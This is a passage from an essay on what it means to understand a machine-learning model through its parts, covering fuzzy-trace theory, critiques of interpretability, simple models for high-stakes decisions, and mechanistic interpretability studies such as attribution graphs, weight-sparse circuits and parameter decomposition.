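In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Broniatowski (2021) gives a different account of understanding. It draws on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory of memory and decision-making, which holds that people store information in two forms at once. The verbatim form keeps the exact details, such as "a 6.1342% chance of rain". The gist is a simple statement of what the information means to the person, such as "essentially no chance of rain". According to the theory, people prefer to base decisions on the simplest gist that still distinguishes their options.

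Broniatowski uses this distinction to separate explanation, which describes how a model produced its output, from interpretation, which relates the output to a person's goals and values. Suppose a model helps a doctor decide whether to prescribe antibiotics for a throat infection. An explanation would show the patient's symptoms, each multiplied by its weight, and the resulting 5–10% probability that the illness is bacterial. An interpretation would be that antibiotics will almost certainly not help, may have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by encouraging resistance.

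On this account, a person can carry out every step of a model without having interpreted it. The clerk with the lettered loan tree is an extreme example, but a clerk with the original tree might not have interpreted it either. She can report that an applicant was refused because he answered no, yes and no, but she may not be able to tell him that getting a job would change the outcome, which is what he needs to know.

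Broniatowski cites evidence that experts rely on gist more than novices. Experienced doctors, for example, sometimes prescribe antibiotics when a bacterial infection is improbable, because they treat a small risk to a very sick patient as different in kind from no risk. He also stresses that people differ in mathematical skill and in how much they like to deliberate, so no single presentation will suit everyone. Extensive psychological research underlies the theory, but he says the data that directly support his distinction between interpretation and explanation are preliminary.

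His account only partly overlaps with the composition criterion, because he mainly asks whether a person can make sense of an output and act on it, while the criterion concerns whether a person understands the model that produced it. In the apartment experiments, the people who could best predict the model's output were not better at deciding what to do with it, which is a good reason to treat these questions separately.

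### Whether a gist must come from the parts

Researchers still disagree about how understanding arises. Broniatowski holds that people form the gist in parallel with the details and do not derive one from the other. If this were also true of how people understand models, someone could grasp what a whole model does without putting its parts together.

One of Broniatowski's own examples suggests that some gists do involve derivation. A program that sorts online behaviour into "malicious" and "not malicious" is right only 26.7% of the time. A novice concludes that it is useless, but a computer scientist sees that reversing all its answers would make it right 73.3% of the time. She may see this very quickly, but it follows from the accuracy figure and the fact that, with only two possible answers, reversing a wrong one makes it right. Broniatowski's theory seems to leave room for such cases,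 since he allows that the different mental representations can build on one another.

Understanding a model also differs from taking in a number or a story. A reader who sees a forecast of 6% only has to decide what it means for her day at the beach. The sentence "People without a job need both savings and a home" doesn't appear in the loan tree, so someone has to work it out from the questions before anyone can use it as a gist. If a policy has thousands of rules, a reader who glances at it may learn little more than that it is complicated.

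People can use a gist without having worked it out themselves. A loan officer can learn how the policy works from a colleague, or pick up a rough idea from years of decisions. But a gist can be simple and memorable and still be false. "The bank lends to homeowners" would usually serve her well, but it would mislead her about a homeowner with no job and no savings. To know that a gist is right, somebody must derive it from the model's parts or test it on enough cases.

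### Whether interpretability is the right goal

Maya Krishnan doubts that researchers should aim for interpretability. According to Andrea Pederferri's summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that the concept is neither intuitively clear nor easy to put into technical practice. She also argues that people mostly want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as fairness or privacy, and so should state those ends directly and consider every way of achieving them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) quotes her complaint that the field is "characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself".

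This is persuasive when the aim is specific. A bank that wants to know whether it approves men and women with similar finances at similar rates can compare its decisions without anyone understanding the model. Similarly, the warning in the apartment experiment helped people correct the model's mistakes without explaining anything about the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* accepts the practical lesson and recommends comparing interpretability methods with alternatives wherever safety is at stake. *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) had already urged researchers to find out what the people who demand interpretability want.

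The best reply to Krishnan is an argument Doshi-Velez and Kim had already made. They agree that many systems, such as those for sorting mail by postal code and avoiding aircraft collisions, need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have tested the system thoroughly in real use. Explanation becomes necessary when nobody can state the system's aim completely. For example, a bank can test for the kinds of bias it has thought of, but its model may have learned one that nobody anticipated.

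For example, the pneumonia model linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Doctors could spot this problem by reading the model, even though no one had any particular reason to test for it beforehand.

This is a better answer to the claim that people rarely need interpretability than to the claim that interpretability is ill-defined. The composition criterion is one attempt at a definition, but people who meet it may still miss mistakes or misjudge accuracy. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues assume researchers can't measure interpretability directly, so they measure separate abilities instead. Krishnan recommends something similar. This approach loses little as long as one of the abilities is finding problems nobody has listed in advance.

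### Simple models for high-stakes decisions

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin accepts that people often need to understand a model, and argues that in high-stakes decisions they should use one simple enough to follow. The usual alternative is to keep a complex model and explain it afterwards with a simpler approximation. According to Broniatowski's summary, Rudin objects that such explanations can misrepresent how the complex model works. An approximation may be accurate near one case without showing how far that accuracy extends. In the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and colleagues criticize reviews of the field for failing to distinguish explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model.

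The loan tree shows how a local explanation can mislead. Savings make no difference to the decision for the unemployed man with the rented flat, so an accurate explanation of the decisions near his case would give them no importance. But for an unemployed homeowner with 40,000 in savings, they determine the decision. Someone who generalised from the first case would give the second applicant bad advice, a mistake that someone who could read the tree would avoid.

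Broniatowski replies that a simple model is interpretable only to people with the right background. A reader needs to know some statistics to understand a linear model or a rule list, and some medicine to spot a mistake like the one about asthma. The model also does not show causes or how a doctor should weigh the risks of a treatment. The apartment experiments support this reply, because people who saw a very simple model did not make better decisions with it.

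Simplicity can also make a model less accurate. Broniatowski describes a method for learning rule lists whose designers explicitly do not try to match the accuracy of black-box classifiers. In medicine, a less accurate model may harm patients. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite several studies in which simple models were as accurate as complex ones, so whether simplicity reduces accuracy has to be checked in each case.

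Given these replies, Rudin's argument is weak as a claim that seeing the model helps ordinary users make better decisions, but stronger as a claim about people who check a model before and after it goes into use, as the researchers did when they found apartments that the price model would get wrong. High stakes alone do not make an interpretable model necessary. Aircraft collision avoidance is a matter of life and death, but engineers can specify what counts as a collision and test for it extensively.

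### Which uses need comprehension through the parts

People who have to apply a model without a computer, such as field workers using a short decision rule, must be able to carry out its steps. A small model with visible parts is better for them. They need to know what the inputs mean, but not necessarily everything the rule implies.

Someone who uses a model to help decide individual cases often doesn't need to work out how it behaves. She would probably benefit more from knowing how accurate it has been on similar cases, forming her own view first, and getting a warning when a case is unusual. The apartment experiments give some support to the last two.

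People who are refused a loan want to know what they could change. A program can often find out by altering an applicant's details and rerunning the model, even if nobody understands the model. US lending rules require a creditor to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal and to describe accurately the factors it considered. A bank could explain one refusal without being able to state its whole policy, but it must at least know which facts the model used.

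Understanding a model through its parts matters most to people responsible for the whole policy. A regulator may want to know whether any combination of circumstances shuts out a group of applicants, and a bank's directors may want to know what happens if they change one of the model's questions. Software can compute either answer once somebody thinks to ask. A person has to find the questions nobody has thought of, by reading the model's parts, working out what they imply together, and knowing enough about lending or medicine to recognise a problem.

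## Attempts to explain neural networks part by part

The bank in the earlier examples wrote its loan tree as plain English questions, so each part already had a meaning. Training a neural network produces only a long list of numbers, so anyone who wants to understand the network through its parts must first find parts that mean something. The field of mechanistic interpretability attempts this, and its results are the most direct evidence on whether the composition criterion can apply to large networks. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares a language model to a tomato plant, which a gardener can grow without knowing how it works.

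### Features, circuits and pieces of weights

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Circuit Tracing* that one cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look beyond single neurons for *features*, patterns of activity that ideally each correspond to one concept.

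To find features, researchers train a second network to reproduce the activity of the first. The second network has far more units, and training penalises it for using many at once, so each unit tends to specialise. A researcher then reads passages of text that activate a unit and labels the unit, for example as "Texas". A *circuit* is a group of features or other parts, and the connections through which they produce some behaviour. If the labels are right, a circuit meets the composition criterion, because the features are parts with meanings and the connections show how they combine.

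Parameter decomposition divides the original network's weights instead. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each table of weights into a sum of simple pieces, chosen so that only a few matter for any one input. They prefer this to training a second network because the second may reach similar outputs by different steps.

### A network that adds numbers on a circle

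*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites 2023 work by Neel Nanda and colleagues as evidence that networks sometimes learn genuine algorithms. Nanda's team explained a small transformer that had learned to add whole numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

The method treats numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock. If the prime is 7, each step is a seventh of a turn, so 5 is five sevenths of a turn and 4 is four sevenths. Together they make nine sevenths, which ends in the same place as two sevenths. This matches the remainder of 2 when 5 + 4 is divided by 7.

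A cosine and a sine are enough to specify a position on the circle. Let w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number from 1 to 112. The parts for the first number, a, are cos(wa) and sin(wa), and the parts for the second number, b, are cos(wb) and sin(wb). Two identities from school trigonometry combine them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

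A third identity gives a score to each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The score is 1 if c is the right remainder and less than 1 otherwise. With k = 1, however, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, so a tiny error in the arithmetic could give a wrong answer the highest score. The network avoids this by adding the scores for several values of k. With k = 1 and k = 30, for instance, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores about 1.90, a gap more than sixty times larger than with k = 1 alone.

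This is about as good an example of the composition criterion as anyone has found in a trained network. A person who knows the parts and the identities can show that the method works for all 12,769 pairs of numbers without trying any of them. The meanings of the parts also don't depend on the network's answers, since cos(wa) depends only on the input a. But the task has an exact solution that mathematicians already knew, and someone who doesn't remember trigonometry would be no better off than the clerk with the lettered loan tree.

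### Measuring an explanation by the proof it allows

The trained network only approximates these formulas, so the identities prove that the ideal method is correct but don't prove that the network is. The simplest way to prove something about the network itself is to run all 12,769 pairs and count the right answers, which requires no understanding of how the network works. Someone who knows about the sines and cosines could instead work out how far each part of the network strays from its formula and show that the combined errors are too small to change the answer. If the explanation is right, this second proof can be much shorter, particularly for large primes, because the number of pairs grows as the square of the prime.

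Some researchers have proposed measuring understanding by proof length, so that a better explanation of a model permits a shorter proof of the model's accuracy. The measure must also account for the strength of the guarantee, since "the network is right at least 0% of the time" is true of every network and needs no proof.

Proof length is in one respect a better measure than description length, because it includes the work of deriving a conclusion as well as stating the parts. A proof that checks every input separately would be far too long for a language model. These models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token prompts, so only a proof that uses the model's structure could cover them.

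But a computer can check a proof that no person could read, and a short proof may still need more intermediate results than a person can follow. Proofs also have to allow for the worst case, so small unexplained errors in each part can add up until the guarantee is worthless. This can happen even when the explanation is good enough for a person to predict nearly everything the network does.

### Tracing single answers from a commercial model

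Language models are much harder to explain than the adding network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It uses *attribution graphs*, diagrams that show which features contributed to one answer and how strongly each feature affected the others.

One prompt requires the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model outputs "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to activate features that make "Austin" a more likely output. The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to "Austin". To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features inside the real model and activated the ones for California, and the output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence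 that the label "Texas" roughly describes what those features do.

The diagram readers see has only a handful of boxes because Lindsey and colleagues grouped features by hand, and they describe such diagrams as subjective simplifications. According to Ameisen and colleagues, who developed the method, about a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Removing the less important ones typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers the explained share of behaviour by 20%. The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, too many for anyone to combine without grouping them.

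The graphs also take as given which earlier words the model attends to, so they can't explain why it attends to them. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) later extended the method to cover this. The features also don't fully reproduce the original model. In a test on a small 18-layer model, the version built from features chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original had answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would presumably have been higher on easy text. When the researchers study a prompt in detail, they make up the difference with correction terms that have no meaning.

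Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on those, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The estimate comes from the people who built the tool, and researchers may disagree about what counts as a satisfying explanation. Researchers at five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

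### Networks with very few connections

Another way to get meaningful parts is to train the network to have fewer connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task. To check a circuit, they froze every other part of the model at its average value, so that those parts carried no information about the prompt. On average, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

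The circuit that closes a quoted string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the model, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal selects the matching mark. A person can hold all of these parts in mind and deduce from them that the model closes each string with the kind of mark that opened it.

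The circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two provides a stronger test of understanding. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's signal over all the tokens so far, and chooses two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose that each opening bracket counts as 1 and that the threshold is 0.15. A simple list with one opening bracket among ten tokens has an average of 0.1 and gets one closing bracket. A nested list with two among ten has an average of 0.2 and gets two. (These numbers are invented.)

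Anyone who understands this can predict two mistakes. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, so the model should wrongly choose one bracket. If a comment before a simple list contains a stray opening bracket, so that two of the twelve tokens are opening brackets, the average rises to 0.17 and the model should wrongly choose two. Gao and colleagues tested both cases, and the complete model made both mistakes. Ordinary models of similar ability also made the first mistake on very long lists.

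This comes closer to meeting the composition criterion than anything in the attribution graphs, because the researchers used the meanings of the model's parts to derive facts about its behaviour on new inputs. However, they chose the three circuits by hand for their apparent simplicity, and each took roughly a day of one researcher's time. Most of the model lies outside these circuits. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, and components that the explanation leaves out have another 1,217.

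Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable systems. They have tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one to help explain the ordinary one, but they describe the results as preliminary.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights in sparse models. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

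### Six pieces or a hundred and fifty

Bushnaq and colleagues applied parameter decomposition to an ordinary language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method divided the model into about 10,000 pieces that do something, and the model uses an average of 205 of them at each token. At one minute per piece, a person could examine them all in about a month of full-time work.

In one example, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost" in the sentence "The princess lost her crown". The researchers traced this prediction to six parts of the model. Four carry the information that a princess is female, and two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. The explanation looks complete and easy for anybody to follow.

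Bushnaq and colleagues then tested whether the other pieces were irrelevant. If so, it should make no difference whether they are on, off or partly on. So they searched for the combination of settings for these pieces that would damage the prediction most. A second search, for a set of pieces that could withstand this test, produced a set of 150.

| Probability of "her" | Six pieces | 150 pieces |
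|---|---|---|
| With the other pieces off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| With the most damaging combination of other pieces | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Both sets on their own favour "her" more strongly than the full model does, which suggests that they omit parts of the model that favour other words. The six pieces are enough to produce the answer but are a small part of what the model does to reach it. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same problem affects much of the earlier work on circuits, which usually tested a circuit by switching off the rest of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues do not try to explain the full set of 150.

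When the researchers changed the sentence to "The prince lost his crown", the search found 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 from the first sentence. Anyone who managed to understand the first explanation would therefore have a good start on the second. In another example, the model needed 158 pieces to close an angled bracket, although a misleadingly simple explanation included only 14.

On ordinary text, a version of the model that uses only the pieces judged important for each token predicts about as well as the original did after 8 to 12% of its training. The figure rises to 27% when the remaining pieces are randomly left partly on. So the pieces that a reader would study leave out much of what the model learned. The diagrams of how the pieces interact show how strongly one piece affected another on a particular prompt, but a person could not use them to calculate the output.

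### When every part has an explanation

Even if researchers could one day explain every weight and every piece of a neural network, they might still not understand the network. A computer scientist can know how a transistor switches current, how transistors make up a processor, how the processor runs a program, and how to write a program that trains a network, yet not know how the trained network arrives at its answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point when they call neural networks an example of the pitfalls of reductionism. If thousands of researchers each explained one small circuit, someone would still have to combine their thousands of explanations.

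A common reply is that engineers constantly build complicated systems out of parts they understand, and they understand the results, so parts can form a comprehensible whole if somebody designs them to. But nobody designed a trained network this way, and a comprehensible system with the same abilities may be much harder to build. Sceptics also doubt that people understand complicated systems as well as this reply implies.

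A second reply is that knowing the lower level makes it possible to find a simpler description of the level above. Someone who has worked out that a group of transistors stores one bit can call it a memory cell and forget about the transistors, much as a reader of the loan tree can replace two questions with "homeowners with savings". This works for computers because their designers made memory cells behave the same way whatever surrounds them. A group of neurons might have no such summary, or might have one that fails whenever some other part of the network is active.

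I think the argument shows that a network isn't necessarily interpretable just because each of its parts is. It doesn't show that a person can never understand a whole network from its parts, and the adding network is a counterexample to that stronger claim. Understanding a network this way depends on whether explanations of small groups of its parts remain true when a person puts them together.

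Bushnaq and colleagues try to secure this through their training method. They describe a worthless decomposition in which somebody invents a separate piece for every text in the training data and builds it to give the right output for that text alone. These pieces reproduce the model's behaviour on the training data but reveal nothing about how the model works, rather like the tables in Zadrozny's theorem. To exclude such cases, Bushnaq and colleagues require that pieces which don't matter for an input can be on or off in any combination without affecting the output. An explanation of one sentence then remains valid when a person combines it with explanations of others. Their own decomposition meets this requirement only partly. It holds up reasonably well when a computer spends 20 steps searching for a damaging combination, but fails completely after 160. They say it is unclear how much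 robustness would be enough.

### Whether a huge model has an explanation that fits in a person's head

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that trying to explain advanced models part by part is probably hopeless. The weights of such a model take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph, which would take up less than a kilobyte. If that were possible, they suggest, the model itself could have been far smaller. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists do not try to predict by tracking each molecule.

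Critics of this approach argue that a summary short enough to grasp will leave out the rare cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, which are often the cases where a system does harm. They also consider the field's record poor. For example, DeepMind researchers took months to find a group of neurons involved in one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and those neurons worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

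The comparison between a terabyte and a paragraph is weaker than it looks. One sentence can explain how to use a telephone directory, even though nobody could shorten the directory to a paragraph. Much of a language model's size may similarly be used to store facts, which a person could look up as needed. A reader also doesn't need to hold the full explanation in mind at once, as with a large decision tree. But that helps only if she can treat sections of the model mostly separately, and the 150 pieces behind a single pronoun give reason to doubt this.

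The argument about rare cases is stronger. The six-piece explanation of "her" is the kind of tidy summary that Hendrycks and Hiscott have in mind, and it leaves out nearly everything that happens when other pieces are active. But the explanation of the bracket circuit was also short, and it still led researchers to unusual cases in which the model failed. Understanding a mechanism can reveal exceptions that a list of typical examples would not. So far, though, this has worked on small models doing simple tasks.

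Some supporters of mechanistic interpretability accept much of this. Gao and colleagues write that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the opposite is true, a conjecture they call explanatory optimism. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more hopeful, and in an essay he looked forward to an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott, writing partly in response, answer that an MRI scan shows which areas of the brain are active but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron.

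Google DeepMind has moved towards judging these methods by whether they help with a practical task. In March 2025, some of its researchers announced that they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, a leading method for finding features. The method did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in what users typed. Testing methods on a task is a sensible way to choose a detector, and it follows Krishnan's advice to state the aim and compare every means of achieving it. But the result gives little evidence about whether people can understand the features. A feature could be clear to a person and still make a poor detector, just as people who understood the apartment formula were no better at pricing apartments.

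Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns spread across many neurons and use them to control traits such as honesty. A developer might make a model safer this way without being able to derive its behavior from its parts. That would be a good outcome, though it would mean giving up on the composition criterion for these models.

### Parts that nobody has a word for

Even a network that divides neatly into parts may use concepts that people lack. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that networks often solve problems using concepts that are not obvious to humans. One piece in the "princess" example responds to women's names and text about women, but also to a range of other contexts, perhaps scientific ones. Bushnaq and colleagues could not work out what another piece does. It activates on short passages that seem to run from one marker to another, but they could not identify the markers.

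Some of these parts may be mixtures that a better method would separate. Others might be real concepts for which no language has a word. A researcher could coin a word, but calling a feature "blick" gives a reader no more information than calling it "feature 362". The reader still has to learn from examples when the feature applies and then recognise it in new text, which is the same requirement that excluded Zadrozny's tables. Researchers could test whether people can do this by showing them passages that activate the feature and asking them to sort new ones.

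People learn new concepts throughout their lives, so this is not impossible. Medical students, for example, learn to recognise a heart murmur. The experiments with merge sort and aliens suggest that learning a concept well before having to use it may help.

The number of features is the bigger obstacle. Lindsey and colleagues use 30 million to analyze Claude 3.5 Haiku. Looking at each for one minute would take a person 57 years without sleep, and learning a new concept takes longer than a minute. Nobody could learn that many, so a reader would have to rely on a much smaller number of general concepts or study only the features relevant to her question.

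### Understanding with an AI assistant

Gao and colleagues think circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models might be so large that researchers need AI systems to understand them. Researchers already use AI this way on a small scale. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model label their pieces and found that several labels were incomplete, including some for pieces that respond mainly to a token's position near the start of a text.

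Whether a model counts as comprehensible in these circumstances depends on what the assistant does. Suppose a regulator asks whether a bank's neural network ever penalises people for changing jobs. If the assistant studies the network and answers "no", the regulator has learned a fact about the network as she might from a colleague, without deriving it from the parts. If the assistant shows her the three circuits that respond to employment history, explains what each one does and answers her questions until she can see why the answer is no, the assistant has acted as a teacher and she has understood something about the network.

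Disqualifying her because she needed help would be too strict. People learn nearly everything difficult from teachers and books, and the in-practice reading already allows a person some tools. A reasonable test is to take the assistant away, leave her with her notes, and ask her a question the two of them have not discussed. Muggleton and colleagues similarly require people to apply a program without seeing it again. If she can answer only by asking the assistant, she does not understand the network, though the assistant may.

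The assistant might also be wrong. AI assistants are typically neural networks that nobody fully understands, so a person who relies on one's word is trusting one opaque model about another. She could ask it for a proof and have a simple program check each step. That would give her good reason to believe the conclusion, but a proof of a million steps would not help her understand why the original network behaves as it does.

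### Insight and tests of comprehension

Each of these projects measures interpretability without testing whether an outsider can work out what the network does. Lindsey and colleagues report how often they themselves gained insight. Gao and colleagues count the connections in a circuit and acknowledge that this doesn't fully capture what people ordinarily mean by interpretability. Bushnaq and colleagues give a language model several passages that activate a part of the network and one that doesn't, and ask it to find the odd one out. If the model succeeds, the activating passages have something in common. But a machine is judging the meaning of one part at a time, which doesn't test whether a person can combine the meanings of 150 parts.

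Predictions that could have failed are better evidence. Researchers predicted the bracket mistakes, and also that replacing Texas with California would change the answer to Sacramento. Bushnaq and colleagues altered one piece of their model by hand and got it to complete emoticons with a surprised face, as they intended, though they say they picked an easy case. These results show that experts who have studied a mechanism closely can know enough about it to predict or change what the model does, but not how much of that knowledge came from the parts, because they had also seen many examples of the model's behaviour.

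A controlled experiment could test whether studying the bracket circuit helps people predict the model's mistakes better than studying its answers does. One group of programmers would study the circuit, and another would spend the same time looking at the model's answers to ordinary lists. Both would then predict which new lists the model will get wrong. The researchers could repeat this with the 14-piece and 158-piece explanations of the angled bracket to find out whether people predict better with an accurate explanation or one they can follow.
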